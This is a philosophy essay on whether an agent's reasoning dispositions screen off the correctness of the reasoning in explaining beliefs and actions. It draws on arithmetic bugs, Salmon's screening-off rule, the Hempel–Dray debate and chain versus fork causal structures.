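# Reasoning dispositions and the correctness of reasoning in explaining what agents believe and do

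## The question: dispositions, correctness and screening off

People can explain a belief or action by citing how somebody tends to reason ("he always assumes the worst") or by citing the fact that somebody reasoned correctly ("she concluded that the bridge was unsafe because that is what the measurements showed"). Philosophers of mind, action and science disagree about whether the second kind of explanation adds anything to a complete explanation of the first kind. The dispute is easiest to see in a small case, where one can write down all the reasoning.

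Two pupils are adding two-digit numbers in columns. The first carries a ten whenever the units come to ten or more. The second never carries from the units. She just writes the last digit of their sum and then adds the tens. Both write 68 for 23 + 45, but for 27 + 45 the first writes 72 and the second writes 62. Of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, 55 sum to 9 or less, so the second pupil avoids the error on 55% of random sums.

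The first pupil wrote 72 because he carries and the sum was 27 + 45. Those two facts determine what he will write. It is also true that 72 is right, but that seems to add nothing to the explanation of why he wrote it. The second pupil wrote 62 because she doesn't carry and the sum was 27 + 45. This is the same kind of explanation, and nobody thinks it is incomplete because it doesn't mention correctness.

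Researchers on arithmetic teaching have long worked this way. Brown and Burton (1978), in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, described a computer system for explaining why a student makes a mistake, not just identifying it. Brown and Van Lehn report that such programs examined thousands of students' work and produced a large catalogue of systematic errors in subtraction. They call these errors bugs. VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, describes bugs as "small, local misconceptions" that cause systematic errors. Marking answers right or wrong is a poor way to find a bug. The IRIS Center, which publishes guidance for teachers, recommends setting at least three to five problems of the same type and looking for a pattern. Even with that many problems, our second pupil would get all three random sums right about one time in six, and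 all five about one time in twenty.

### Reasoning dispositions

A reasoning disposition is a standing tendency to move from certain beliefs, desires or inputs to certain conclusions or choices, described without saying whether the reasoning is correct. For example, "carries a ten when the units reach ten" describes a reasoning disposition, but "adds properly" does not, because it implies that the reasoning is correct.

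A person can have a disposition without showing it all the time. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* gives the example of a hot-tempered person, who tends to respond angrily to minor provocations and to cool off slowly after a fight, but who may be perfectly calm this morning. Other circumstances can also override a disposition, and a full description of the disposition has to include them. In an example from Ross and Schroeder's *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (2011), Hannah has made the sandwiches in the fridge and told Sarah that the one on the right is almond butter. Sarah offers it to a guest without allergies who asks for almond butter. But she gives her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, the tuna sandwich, because the one on the right might be peanut butter and she cannot tell the two apart by looking. Her evidence is the same on both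 occasions. Ross and Schroeder's explanation is that people have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain propositions as true in their reasoning, since nobody has time to consider every possibility, and that these dispositions are overridden when a mistake would obviously have serious consequences.

Ross and Schroeder propose this as part of an account of what belief is, which is a separate issue. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), for instance, reject Schwitzgebel's view that having a belief is having the right dispositions, and hold that beliefs are relations to structured mental representations. But their own theory relies on generalizations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs, which are also facts about how minds pass from one state to another. Whichever view of belief one accepts, one can still ask whether correctness explains anything that these facts do not.

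### Three senses of correctness

"Correctness", the rightness of a piece of reasoning, can mean at least three things:

- the conclusion is true;
- the step conforms to a rule, such as the rules of addition or logical validity (an argument is valid when its premises cannot all be true and its conclusion false);
- the step is one that the agent ought to make.

These can differ even in simple cases. A pupil who misreads 27 + 45 as 28 + 45 and answers 73 has followed the rules of addition but reached a false answer. A pupil who never carries gets the true answer to 23 + 45 without breaking a rule on that sum, but her procedure fails in general. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it is not raining can validly infer anything from the pair, including that the moon is made of cheese, but he ought to give up one of the two beliefs instead.

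Philosophers disagree about how the first sense relates to the third, and *Reasoning, Belief and the Quest for Truth* (Bergamaschi Ganapini 2017) sets out the dispute. Allan Gibbard holds that "correct belief is true belief" and takes correctness to be a normative concept. Several philosophers interpret this as meaning that one ought to believe something only if it is true, and others as meaning that true beliefs are good to have. Bergamaschi Ganapini doubts the second interpretation, because we speak of good students but not of correct ones, and because a true guess may be worth as much as a true belief. On her own account, someone who reasons aims at a conclusion with enough support from normative reasons, which are considerations that really count in its favour. Truth is not the defining aim of reasoning on this account, and a well-supported conclusion can be false.

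So when someone claims that correctness explains something, it matters which kind of correctness they mean. That 27 + 45 is 72 is a fact of arithmetic. On the face of it, it is neither a normative fact (a fact about what someone ought to believe or do, or about what is rational) nor a norm of reasoning (a standard for how one ought to reason). A philosopher could consistently hold that the truth of people's conclusions explains a good deal and that normative facts explain nothing.

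All three senses differ from the agent's own belief that a step is correct. The first pupil may think "I have to carry here", and that thought may well be what makes him carry. But this is a psychological fact about him, and the second pupil can have a similar thought. She may feel quite sure of her 62, and her confidence helps to explain why she doesn't rub it out. Correctness and the belief in it are easy to confuse because, on some accounts, norms guide belief through these judgements. On Ralph Wedgwood's account, as Bergamaschi Ganapini reports it, to engage in a practice and judge which moves conform to its norm is to commit oneself to regulating one's moves by those judgements, so it is irrational to judge a move wrong and make it anyway. But a mistaken judgement can regulate a person's moves as firmly as a sound one. Both sides accept that beliefs about correctness are causes, but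 they disagree about whether correctness itself explains anything further.

### Screening off

The thought that correctness "adds nothing" has a statistical counterpart. Let B be the explanandum (whatever one wants explained), D a disposition, and C the correctness of a piece of reasoning, and write P(B | D) for the probability of B given D. Then D screens off C from B when

P(B | D, C) = P(B | D), although P(B | C) differs from P(B).

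In other words, C alone provides some information about whether B will happen, but it adds none once we know D.

The term comes from Hans Reichenbach, whose *The Direction of Time* was published posthumously in 1956. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains that he recognized two causal arrangements that typically produce screening off. One is a chain. Unprotected sex leads to AIDS only through HIV infection, so among people already infected, how they got the infection makes no difference to their chances of AIDS. The other is a common cause. A fall in atmospheric pressure causes both a storm and a drop in the barometer reading, so once we know the pressure, the barometer reading doesn't further help us predict the storm.

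Salmon (1971), in *Statistical Explanation*, turned the idea into a rule about explanation. When one property screens off another, the screened-off property "must give way" and no longer has explanatory value. He used this rule to reject the explanation of a storm by the barometer's drop. The barometer is relevant to the storm until one learns about the pressure. In another of his examples, a sample of table salt dissolves in water after somebody has cast a dissolving spell on it, but the spell was never relevant, since salt dissolves just as reliably without one. The definition includes its second clause because of this difference, and Papineau likewise speaks of screening off only where there was a correlation to begin with. If dispositions screen off correctness, then correctness is like the barometer rather than the spell, and it helps anyone who doesn't know how people reason to predict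 what they will do.

To check this with the pupils, suppose half the children in a class carry and half never do, and pick a child at random. The probability that this child writes 72 for 27 + 45 is 0.5. Suppose we then learn that the child got an earlier, randomly chosen sum right. Every carrier would have done so, as would 55% of the others, so the probability that this child carries, and hence writes 72, rises to 1/1.55, or about 0.65. If we then learn that the child carries, the probability becomes 1, and if we learn that the child never carries, it becomes 0. In either case, the earlier success makes no further difference.

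In *As Time Goes By*, Glymour finds Reichenbach's notion of screening off ambiguous between a weak version, which requires independence only at particular values of the variables, and the now usual version, which requires it at all of them. The class passes the stronger test because independence holds for both kinds of child. It also meets an extra condition in Salmon's formula, that P(B | D), here 1, must differ from P(B | C), here 0.65. This condition makes the relation run one way, so the habit of carrying screens off the earlier success but not the reverse.

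The correctness of the reasoning that produced 72, rather than of the reasoning behind some earlier sum, can't change the probability of that answer, because the disposition and the sum already put it at 1. As Salmon points out, when every member of a class has some attribute, no further fact about a member can change its probability of having it. This is an easy way to pass the test, and one may wonder how much it proves, since being told that the answer to 27 + 45 is right would also have fixed it at 72. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, Salmon himself came to think by the late 1970s that statistically relevant factors explain little without the causes behind the statistics.

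### Five things one may want explained

Salmon observed that a request for explanation always has the form "Why is this thing, which is A, also B?" Changing A or B changes the question, and a fact that is irrelevant to one question may be relevant to another. The dispute over correctness involves at least five explananda, and people on both sides switch between them.

The narrowest question is why this agent formed this belief or performed this act. *Reasons* (2002), a conference paper, calls it a commonplace among philosophers that beliefs and desires explain human actions, and cites Donald Davidson's term for such a pair, the agent's "primary reason". In an example from Ross and Schroeder, Renzo has to return a DVD within twenty minutes. The express train costs $3 and will get him there in time. The other train costs $2 but has an even chance of missing his stop, in which case he also pays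 a $5 fine. Its average cost is $4.50, so he takes the express. His choice follows from his beliefs, his wish to save money and his way of weighing risks. As with the 72, the fact that the choice was correct seems to add nothing to the explanation.

Suppose, though, that we ask why Renzo got to the shop on time. He did so partly because what he assumed about the train was true. His beliefs and his way of weighing them would have been the same if the express had broken down in a tunnel, so his disposition doesn't screen off correctness in the first sense, truth, from his success. It is harder to say whether the explanation also involves anything normative.

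Different ways of reasoning can also converge on the same answer. Suppose three children add 27 and 45. One carries, another counts on from 27 in tens and then adds five (37, 47, 57, 67, 72), and the third rounds 27 up to 30, gets 75 and subtracts three. Their workings have little in common, and each explains only one child's answer. The correctness of 72 seems to explain why all three agree, and it may seem to be the only explanation that covers them all. But two children who never carry will both get 62, and the mistake in their shared method is enough to explain that agreement. A defender of dispositions can reply that the three good methods also have something in common, which could be described without calling it right. That reply may work, but it needs someone to describe what the methods share.

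A fourth thing to explain is why an agent has the dispositions it has. Brown and Van Lehn wanted a theory that would do this for bugs by predicting which systematic errors students will make while learning a given skill. For the child who carries, the obvious explanation is that a teacher taught the method because it works and would have corrected a different one. The correctness of carrying seems to help explain the child's disposition, even if it doesn't help explain a single answer. But perhaps the explanation needs only the teacher's belief that carrying is correct.

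The last question is how holding a belief for a reason differs from merely being caused to hold it by that reason. Suppose a boy adding two numbers works out that the units, 7 and 5, make 12. The twelve reminds him of his old address, 72 Mill Lane, and he writes 72. The thought that the units make 12 both supports and causes his answer, but he didn't reason his way there. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which reasons cause the belief or action they support by a route that doesn't count as reasoning. Schönherr (2022), in *Doxastic justification through dispositions to cause*, describes the standard view as holding that a belief rests on a reason only if the reason stands in a causal relation to it. Schönherr thinks this requirement is too strong, and that a reason can justify a belief through a mere disposition to sustain it. The boy's case raises the opposite worry, that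 a causal relation isn't enough. His route may seem to fall short of reasoning precisely because the step from 12 to 72 wasn't correct, or because its correctness wasn't why he took it.

### The rival theses

According to one thesis, once we have a full account of an agent's reasoning dispositions and their inputs, correctness adds nothing to the explanation of what the agent believes and does. Correctness would still be a fact about the reasoning, often one worth caring about, and it would still help an observer who knows little about the agent predict what the agent will do. According to the rival thesis, correctness in at least one of its three senses explains something that no norm-free account of dispositions can explain. An older form of this disagreement is the debate between Carl Hempel and William Dray over how historians explain actions.

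Each thesis may hold for some explananda and not for others. Someone can grant that correctness adds nothing to the habit of carrying in explaining why a pupil wrote 72, and still think it is needed to explain why three pupils with different methods agree, or to distinguish the pupil who worked out the answer from the boy who remembered an address. Someone who thinks that dispositions are always enough has to show this for each explanandum separately. Since "correctness" has three senses and there are five explananda, this gives fifteen questions, though several are of little interest.

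## The case for explaining by dispositions alone

In the summer of 1688 Louis XIV eased his military pressure on Holland, which left William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan called this the greatest mistake of Louis's life and explained it mostly by Louis's calculations. Louis was annoyed with James II of England, but he also expected William's landing to start a civil war there and keep the Dutch occupied while he conquered Europe. He didn't foresee how solid the English revolution would be.

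In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), William Dray took this as typical of how historians explain what individuals do. On his view, such an explanation shows that the act was "the thing to have done" for the agent's reasons, so it always includes some appraisal of the act. Louis was wrong about England, but the appraisal requires only that easing the pressure would have been appropriate if the situation had been as he saw it. An act is correct in Dray's sense when it is what the agent ought to do given his own beliefs, aims and principles, even if he has drawn a false conclusion.

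### Two schemas

Carl Hempel held that every scientific explanation brings the thing explained under general laws, and he thought that explanations by reasons were no exception. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965), set out Dray's pattern like this:

1. A was in a situation of type C.
2. In a situation of type C, the appropriate thing to do is x.
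3. Therefore, A did x.

The situation C has to include A's aims and beliefs and the norms A accepts, since otherwise one couldn't judge whether x was appropriate. Hempel thought that this pattern could not explain why A did x, and put another in its place:

1. A was in a situation of type C.
2. A was a rational agent.
3. In a situation of type C, any rational agent will do x.
4. Therefore, A did x.

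In the 1963 version that *Dray on Rational Explanation* (1966) reproduces, a rational agent "will probably do x", so the premises make the act likely rather than certain. The argument for preferring Hempel's pattern is the same for both versions:

1. An answer to "Why did A do x?" must give information that, if true, would be good grounds for believing that A did x.
2. The fact that x was appropriate is grounds for believing that A ought to have done x, but not that A did it.
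3. What closes the gap is a descriptive statement about A, that A was disposed at the time to do what was appropriate in such situations.
4. Once we have that statement and a description of the situation, the judgement that x was appropriate has no more work to do.

The second premise rests on how often people fail to do the appropriate thing. According to Hempel, even when their beliefs and aims are clear, they may overlook something they know, lose sight of part of what they want, or make a mistake in working out what to do. On a Wednesday, a man who wants milk and knows that the shop shuts at five on Wednesdays should go before five, but he may drive there at half past five because he has forgotten what day it is.

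Learning that x was appropriate gives us some reason to expect x, but only because people are mostly disposed to do what is appropriate. If we knew that a certain teenager always did the opposite of the sensible thing, the same information would lead us to expect him not to do x.

Hempel argues for the last premise by asking what kind of doubt would threaten an explanation. If someone doubted Trevelyan's account of Louis, evidence that Louis tended to count on his enemies' quarrels would help defend it, whether or not that tendency was wise. Arguing that a good strategist would have approved of easing the pressure on Holland would not help.

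Another of Hempel's examples makes the point more sharply, although he uses it for a slightly different purpose. You are offered one metal ball from either of two urns. One contains platinum and lead balls and the other gold and silver balls, in unknown proportions. You value platinum, gold, silver and lead in the ratio 1000:100:10:1. If you follow a cautious rule and make the worst outcome as good as possible, you will draw from the gold and silver urn. If you follow a hopeful rule and aim for the best possible outcome, you will draw from the platinum and lead urn. Decision theorists have proposed several such rules and have not agreed on which is rational. Hempel concludes that there is often no such thing as *the* appropriate act, which is already a problem for Dray's pattern. But if we know that Ann follows the hopeful rule, we know which urn she will choose, even if we don't know which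 rule is rational.

Hempel treats "rational" in his own pattern as a descriptive term of psychology, like "IQ", rather than as a norm. People's ideas about what intelligence ought to be influence how they design an intelligence test, but once they have fixed the scoring, how somebody scores is a matter of fact. Hempel also came to separate his objection to Dray from his views about laws. In 1974, replying to Addis's criticism of his account in *On Defending the Covering-Law “Model”*, he said his main complaint had always been that a norm cannot explain why somebody in fact did something, not that Dray's pattern conflicts with the covering-law model. He argued that such an explanation needs a statement that the person was disposed to act in accordance with the norm. Many philosophers now reject Hempel's view that all explanation requires laws, but they can still accept this argument.

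A more serious difficulty, which Hempel himself raises, is that we usually work out what people believe and want by assuming that they act rationally. If we always do this, "A was a rational agent" can never turn out false, and then it explains nothing. His example is Bismarck's editing of the Ems telegram in 1870. The King of Prussia had sent Bismarck a restrained account of a meeting with a French emissary. Bismarck cut it so that it read like an insult to France, because he wanted a war and expected the French to start one. Historians know more about this decision than about most because he described his reasons in his memoirs. But he must have considered other ways of editing the text, and the record doesn't show what he thought of them. If we infer that he found them less promising because he didn't choose them, we are using his rationality to fill in his beliefs, and can't then use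 those beliefs as evidence that he was rational.

Hempel answers that we sometimes have independent evidence of what a person believes and wants, and sometimes find that the person still acted irrationally, like the man who forgot it was Wednesday. This seems right, but the difficulty mostly affects the very general disposition that Hempel chose. The case for dispositions is stronger when they are specific. We can check "she never carries" or "he counts on his enemies' quarrels" without assuming that the person is sensible in general, so the difficulty affects them less.

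### Showing the point of an act

Dray published his book before Hempel made this objection, but one can construct an answer from it. In Dray's view, showing that an act was the thing to do is a different kind of explanation from showing that it was the thing people generally do. He takes an example from Trevelyan's account of the smoke over London, in which King William, who had weak lungs, lived at Hampton Court when he could and at Kensington when he must. Dray thinks this can mean either that any person in his position would have done the same or that any *sensible* person would have, and that the explanation can be satisfactory on both readings. Someone who assumes that all explanation works by laws will notice only the first reading.

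Dray adds that exceptions affect the two kinds differently. If people in William's position often stay in the smoke, a law that they leave is false, but the principle that they ought to leave is not refuted, and Dray thinks it still explains the actions of those who follow it. He makes the same point in his chapter *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, where he says that the force of such an explanation doesn't depend on whether all people, or any particular class of them, apply the principle.

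This is true of principles, but it seems to count against Dray. Suppose William had stayed in London through one smoky week when nothing kept him there. The principle was as sound that week as any other, so it can't explain why he left on other occasions and stayed on this one. The explanation must be something that differed between the occasions, such as what he noticed, what he wanted or how he was inclined to weigh these things.

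Dray is right that people often want to know the point of an act. If someone asks what was good about moving to Hampton Court, the answer has to mention something good about it. But "Why was it sensible for William to move?" and "Why did William move?" have different explananda and can have different answers. If William had gone there for the hunting, the smoke would still have made the move sensible, but it wouldn't have been why he moved. Dray can exclude this case because he wants the considerations that convinced the agent. But it is a psychological fact that they convinced him, and this fact, rather than the merit of the considerations, distinguishes the smoke from the hunting.

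Another way to defend Dray is to attack Hempel's first premise, that an explanation must give grounds for expecting the event. Dray offers a counterexample in which a radio announcer reports that a baseball player has caught a ball high up against the fence. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high can't see how he could have done it. The explanation is that there was a scorekeeper's platform behind him, and he ran up the ladder. This explains how he made the catch without giving grounds for expecting it, so Hempel's premise is too strong if it applies to every kind of explanation. But Hempel can limit the premise to explanations of why something happened, which Dray treats as a separate kind. In any case, the example doesn't support a role for norms in explanation, because the ladder explains the catch without any judgement about whether the fielder ought to have climbed it.

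Dray's account also has trouble with things people do without thinking. He says the historian can still construct a calculation in such cases, the one the agent would have gone through if he had had time. Hempel objects that a calculation nobody performed can't have shaped the decision, and calls such an explanation "simply fictitious". He argues instead that people use a good deal of conscious thought when learning to drive through heavy traffic, use a sewing machine or perform an operation, and later do these things automatically. In Hempel's view, the habit left by this training explains a surgeon's quick movement.

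He also describes an experiment by Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel, published in 1957, in which people made a series of choices between two gambles for small sums, decided by, for example, the roll of a specially marked die. Their choices fitted quite well the hypothesis that each person picks the gamble with the higher expected utility (each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the products added up). But the researchers had inferred these probabilities and values from the choices themselves, and the subjects didn't know them. The inferred probabilities often differed from the real odds, even when the subject could have known those. So the subjects can't have consulted the rule that described their choices, and it isn't clear that they were choosing well, but the researchers could still explain what they chose.

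### Explaining mistakes

Dray's account can accommodate people with false beliefs, strange aims or unusual principles. It has much more difficulty with people who reason badly, because the historian must be able to go through the agent's calculation and find that it works. Yet bad reasoning has explanations too, as the pupil who never carries shows. This suggests an argument from error that dispositions are sufficient for explanation. Correctness can't be part of the explanation of her answer of 62, because her reasoning was incorrect, and the other pupil's answer of 72 has the same kind of explanation. If the explanation of the mistake is complete, it is hard to see what the explanation of the correct answer lacks.

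Dray might reply that the girl has a false belief about how to add and that 62 was the right thing to write given that belief. This may be true of her, but it isn't plausible for every mistake. People often reason in ways they would reject as soon as someone pointed them out, and they don't seem to hold any false belief that would justify what they do.

*Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative* (Grüne-Yanoff 2008) develops the argument with three cases. It argues against the claim that explaining actions by beliefs and desires requires us to portray the agent as rational as possible.

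His first case is the card selection task, which he takes from an experiment by Peter Wason and Diana Shapiro. The experimenters lay four cards on a table, showing A, B, 2 and 3. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The subjects have to pick the cards they need to turn over to test the conditional statement that if a card has an A on one side, the number on the other is even. Only a card with an A and an odd number would make it false, so the right choice is the A and the 3. According to Grüne-Yanoff, the most common response was to pick only the A, and few people checked the 3.

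He explains this by saying that people are disposed to follow modus ponens (from "if A then C" and "A", infer "C") but not modus tollens (from "if A then C" and "not C", infer "not A"). They see that the A should have an even number behind it, but not that the 3 shouldn't have an A behind it. This explains their choice without making them rational. In other versions of the task, many people also turn over the 2, which modus ponens gives them no reason to do. That choice needs a different explanation, perhaps that they pick whatever cards match the wording of the statement, but we can describe that disposition too without calling it sound.

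The second case is wishful thinking. A man sees that it is raining and then says that it isn't. This is baffling until we learn that he believes rain will stop the match, can't bear to miss it, and so has concluded that it isn't really raining. Grüne-Yanoff writes this as a rule that leads from the belief "if p then q" and the desire for not-q to the belief that not-p. No theory of reasoning recommends this rule, but it makes sense of what the man says. The rule is too general, since hardly anyone denies everything that would have unwelcome consequences. A good explanation would also have to cover why he thinks this way about the match but not about his dentist's appointment.

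The third case comes from John Knodel and Etienne van de Walle's study of infant mortality in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Mothers in the same village mostly had the same breastfeeding habits. Between neighbouring regions, the share who never breastfed varied by up to 30 per cent, and infant deaths varied in proportion. These customs seem to have dated from before the sixteenth century. One woman who moved to Bavaria from the north faced condemnation and threats for breastfeeding, and it may have been rational for her to give in. But such reports are rare, and Grüne-Yanoff concludes that most mothers simply did what the women around them did, although they could presumably have noticed that more children survived elsewhere.

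This last case is the weakest of the three as an example of irrationality, because regional statistics don't show how any particular mother reasoned, and people who know little about a danger may do well to copy their neighbours. But the case may be the most useful for the argument about dispositions. We can accept that imitation explains the pattern without first deciding whether imitating was reasonable, which we couldn't do if the explanation depended on the answer.

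Grüne-Yanoff replaces rationality with intelligibility. An explanation must provide a rule that leads from the agent's attitudes to what the agent did. The rule must be general, not made up for a single occasion, and it mustn't allow the agent to conclude just anything. He illustrates the last condition with "tonk", a connective invented by the logician Arthur Prior. It lets one infer "p tonk q" from p, and q from "p tonk q", so a person who reasoned with it could get from any belief to any other. A theory that attributed tonk to somebody would fit whatever she did and therefore explain none of it. These conditions are norms too, but they apply to people who construct explanations, whether of agents or of planets, whereas norms of reasoning apply to the people who reason.

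An opponent can point out that each of the three cases is a local failure in someone who is otherwise fairly sensible. The people who ignored the 3 had understood the instructions and knew what an even number was. Grüne-Yanoff even says it is meaningless to attribute to someone both the belief that A and the belief that not-A at the same time. This concedes a good deal to philosophers such as Davidson and John McDowell, who hold that nobody can have beliefs without being largely rational. The cases show that we can explain a particular step even if it is incorrect, but not that we could explain somebody whose steps were nearly all incorrect.

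Another, less ambitious reply to the argument from error is that mistakes and successes need different kinds of explanation. On this view, a person who reasons well is exercising a capacity to respond to reasons, as Michael Smith holds, and a mistake is a failure to exercise it. The girl who writes 62 doesn't fit this description well, because she is successfully following a different procedure rather than trying and failing to carry. Research on bugs in arithmetic treats such pupils this way.

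### What people think they ought to do

Norms matter to people, and explanations that leave this out are often bad. William, for example, may have left London partly because he thought he ought to look after his health. F. G. Schueler, whom Grüne-Yanoff quotes, argues that if we don't attribute some such evaluation to a person, we no longer treat her as acting for a reason. He concludes that explanations by reasons are always normative, at least in this minimal sense.

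The philosopher David Henderson agrees that the normative content of people's thoughts can be important in explaining what they do, but he denies that "real" correctness, goodness or rationality should be part of the explanation. A historian can report that William thought he ought to leave while believing that William was a hypochondriac who ought to have stayed. Grüne-Yanoff adds that the thought explains the departure only if William tends to do what he thinks he ought to do, and that this tendency is a further fact about him that needs evidence. Some people have firm views about what they ought to do and rarely do it.

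Henderson is more cautious about whether normative facts can be things we explain. It seems natural to ask why someone's decision was good or why a legal system is unjust, and one may wonder whether a social scientist could answer. He gives no final verdict, but suspects that certain moderate positions won't work and that one has to choose between more extreme ones. The case for dispositions doesn't depend on settling this question as long as the thing being explained is what somebody believed or did.

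### Belief in science

Historians and sociologists of science have had a similar argument about theories. David Bloor, in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976), demanded that sociologists explain true and false beliefs, and rational and irrational ones, by the same kinds of cause. He opposed the view that the evidence alone explains why scientists accept good theories, and that only bad theories need to be explained by scientists' politics, training or careers. Larry Laudan, in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), defended a view of this sort. He held that social causes are called for only where the rational merits of a belief fail to explain why people held it.

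In the late eighteenth century, for example, Antoine Lavoisier held that a burning substance combines with oxygen, while Joseph Priestley held until his death that it gives off something called phlogiston. Under Laudan's rule, a historian who finds that the evidence explains why chemists followed Lavoisier can stop there, and should look for social causes of Priestley's persistence only if his reasons don't account for it. Bloor would have the historian look for the same kinds of cause in both cases from the start.

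The claim that rational merits explain a belief is ambiguous. If it means that chemists accepted the oxygen theory because the evidence supported it, then Hempel's objection applies. Strong support for a theory doesn't imply that anyone accepts it, and scientists have ignored some well-supported theories for decades. If it means that chemists accepted the theory because they knew of certain experiments and tended to give them a lot of weight, then the explanation is good, but it appeals to dispositions and inputs. Priestley also knew of experiments and gave them weight, and a historian can describe where his weighing differed from Lavoisier's without saying whose weighing was correct.

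So the case for dispositions supports Bloor's view that rational beliefs need explaining too. It doesn't imply that the explanation must involve social causes, or even that rational and irrational beliefs have the same kinds of cause. Laudan argued that we should find out whether they do rather than assume it, since people who weigh evidence carefully may form their beliefs by quite different processes from people who don't. If he is right, Bloor's demand that we explain both by the same kinds of cause is mistaken as it stands. But a psychologist could still describe the two ways of thinking without evaluating either.

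### The dormitive virtue

In Molière's *Le Malade imaginaire* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, which is a power to put people to sleep. Perhaps explanations by reasoning dispositions are no better, since we learn very little from being told that the girl wrote 62 because she is disposed to write answers like 62.

Hempel discusses the same problem with an example from Gilbert Ryle, a window that breaks because it is brittle. Brittleness alone doesn't explain the break, since brittle windows can last for centuries. The explanation must also include the stone that hit the window. Similarly, a man's greed explains his treason only together with the bribe he was offered. But even with the stone included, one may object that "brittle things break when struck" is just a definition of "brittle". Hempel concedes that this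 objection has some force when a disposition shows itself in only one way.

Most dispositions used in explanations show themselves in many ways, and Hempel argues that this is why they can explain. Iron filings, for example, cling to the ends of a magnetic bar. One end attracts the north pole of a compass needle and the other the south pole. If you break the bar in two, both halves behave in the same ways. We could treat any one of these as the definition of "magnetic", but we can't treat them all as definitions, because together they imply that every iron bar that passes the compass test will also pass the filings test. That is a claim about iron bars, and it could have been false. So if we use a compass to find that a bar is magnetic, and then explain by its magnetism why filings stick to it, our explanation could have been wrong.

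The habit of never carrying passes this test. It leads the girl to write 62 for 27 + 45, 72 for 38 + 44 and 22 for 19 + 13, but to get 23 + 45 right. If she works aloud, we should hear her add the tens without adding one. A teacher who infers the habit from two of these sums and uses it to explain a third makes a claim that the girl's answer to the third could refute. If the only evidence for the habit were the single answer 62, the explanation would be nearly as empty as the candidate's, which is also why Grüne-Yanoff requires the rule to be general. Even the dormitive virtue isn't completely empty, since it locates the cause of sleep in the opium rather than in, say, the doctor's soothing voice.

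The dispositions that make someone a rational agent are more complicated. They respond to beliefs and aims as well as to external events, and Hempel regards beliefs and aims as broadly dispositional too. If Henry believes that the streets are slushy, he will put on galoshes, but only if he also wants to go out, wants to keep his feet dry, thinks that galoshes will do this and isn't in too much of a hurry. The attributions can therefore be wrong in many ways, which is a further reply to the charge that they are empty. This complexity also makes behaviour harder to predict. Hempel compares the rational agent to an ideal gas, which real gases resemble at high temperatures and low pressures. The list of conditions under which people resemble rational agents is long, vague and open-ended.

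This leaves open what unites the many signs of a disposition. We can use physics to explain this for magnets, and for the girl who never carries, we can write down the procedure that produces all her answers. Hempel admits that psychology has no theory of rationality comparable to the theory of electromagnetism, only some loose assumptions, such as that what people do depends jointly on their beliefs and aims. Henry puts on his galoshes, Bismarck shortens a telegram and a surgeon moves her hand, and it is hard to say what these actions have in common except that each was sensible given what the person believed and wanted. If there is no other way to describe what they share, the norm that Hempel removed from the explanation is still in the description of the disposition.

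## What the screening-off test does and does not show

The case for dispositions relies on Salmon's rule that an explanation must exclude a property if another property screens it off. But screening off is a relation between probabilities, and very different causal arrangements can produce the same probabilities. In some of these arrangements, the property the rule excludes is an important cause.

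### Chains and forks

Suppose 200 of the 400 pupils at Hill School have had a lesson on carrying, and 160 of them now carry. Of the 200 who missed the lesson, 40 learned to carry at home. All 400 pupils add 27 and 45. Nine in ten of the pupils who carry write 72, and the rest make slips. One in ten of the pupils who don't carry also write 72, perhaps because they count on their fingers.

Lake School also has 400 pupils, and half of them carry. Yesterday they added 38 and 44 in a noisy room. Of the 200 who carry, 160 got it right, and so did 40 of the 200 who don't. Today they add 27 and 45, with the same success rates as at Hill School. One table describes both schools:

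| Had the lesson (Hill) or got yesterday's sum right (Lake) | Carries | Pupils | Write 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 160 | 144 (90%) |
| Yes | No | 40 | 4 (10%) |
| No | Yes | 40 | 36 (90%) |
| No | No | 160 | 16 (10%) |

At Hill School, 74% of the pupils who had the lesson write 72, compared with 26% of those who missed it. At Lake School, 74% of the pupils who got yesterday's sum right write 72, compared with 26% of those who got it wrong. In both schools the difference disappears once we know whether a pupil carries, so the habit of carrying screens off the lesson at Hill just as it screens off yesterday's answer at Lake.

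But the lesson is a cause of today's answers, and yesterday's answer isn't. The Hill School case is a chain, in which the lesson produces the habit, which produces the answer. If the school had given everybody the lesson, more pupils would have written 72. The Lake School case is a fork, in which the habit produces both answers. If a teacher had corrected yesterday's mistakes in the exercise books last night, nobody would have added better today.

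The two cases differ in the order of events. On the theory of causation that Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes developed, a cause has to raise the probability of its effect, and no event *earlier than or simultaneous with* the cause may screen it off (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition*). The habit comes after the lesson, so it can't disqualify the lesson as a cause, but it comes before yesterday's answer. The probabilities alone don't contain this information. The encyclopedia's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* warns that something can meet all of Reichenbach's numerical conditions for a common cause without being one. The habit at Hill School meets them for the lesson and the answer, but it can't have caused the lesson, which came first.

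If we rejected every cause that a later event screens off, we would have hardly any causes left. Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, builds an argument for this from material in Bertrand Russell. A cause produces a later effect only through something in between, and given the thing in between, it makes no difference whether the cause occurred. So if screened-off events were not causes, nothing would cause anything later than itself. Russell wanted to discredit the notion of cause, but Yablo thinks the argument discredits the requirement that nothing screen off a cause, which seems a much more sensible conclusion.

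Screening off may not even show that the later link explains *better*. The philosopher Robert Brandon suggested that it does in the case of evolution. A pale moth on dark bark is easy for birds to see, whichever genes made it pale, so its colour screens off its genes from its survival. Brandon used such cases to support the view of Ernst Mayr and Stephen Jay Gould that natural selection acts on organisms rather than genes. *Screening-Off and the Units of Selection* (1992) examines Brandon's proposals critically, and Hitchcock (1997), in *Screening-off and Visibility to Selection*, argues that Brandon's reconstruction of Mayr and Gould's argument fails. The colour may screen off the genes merely because it comes later in the chain. A bird's noticing the moth comes later still and screens off the colour, but nobody would conclude that selection acts on the noticing.

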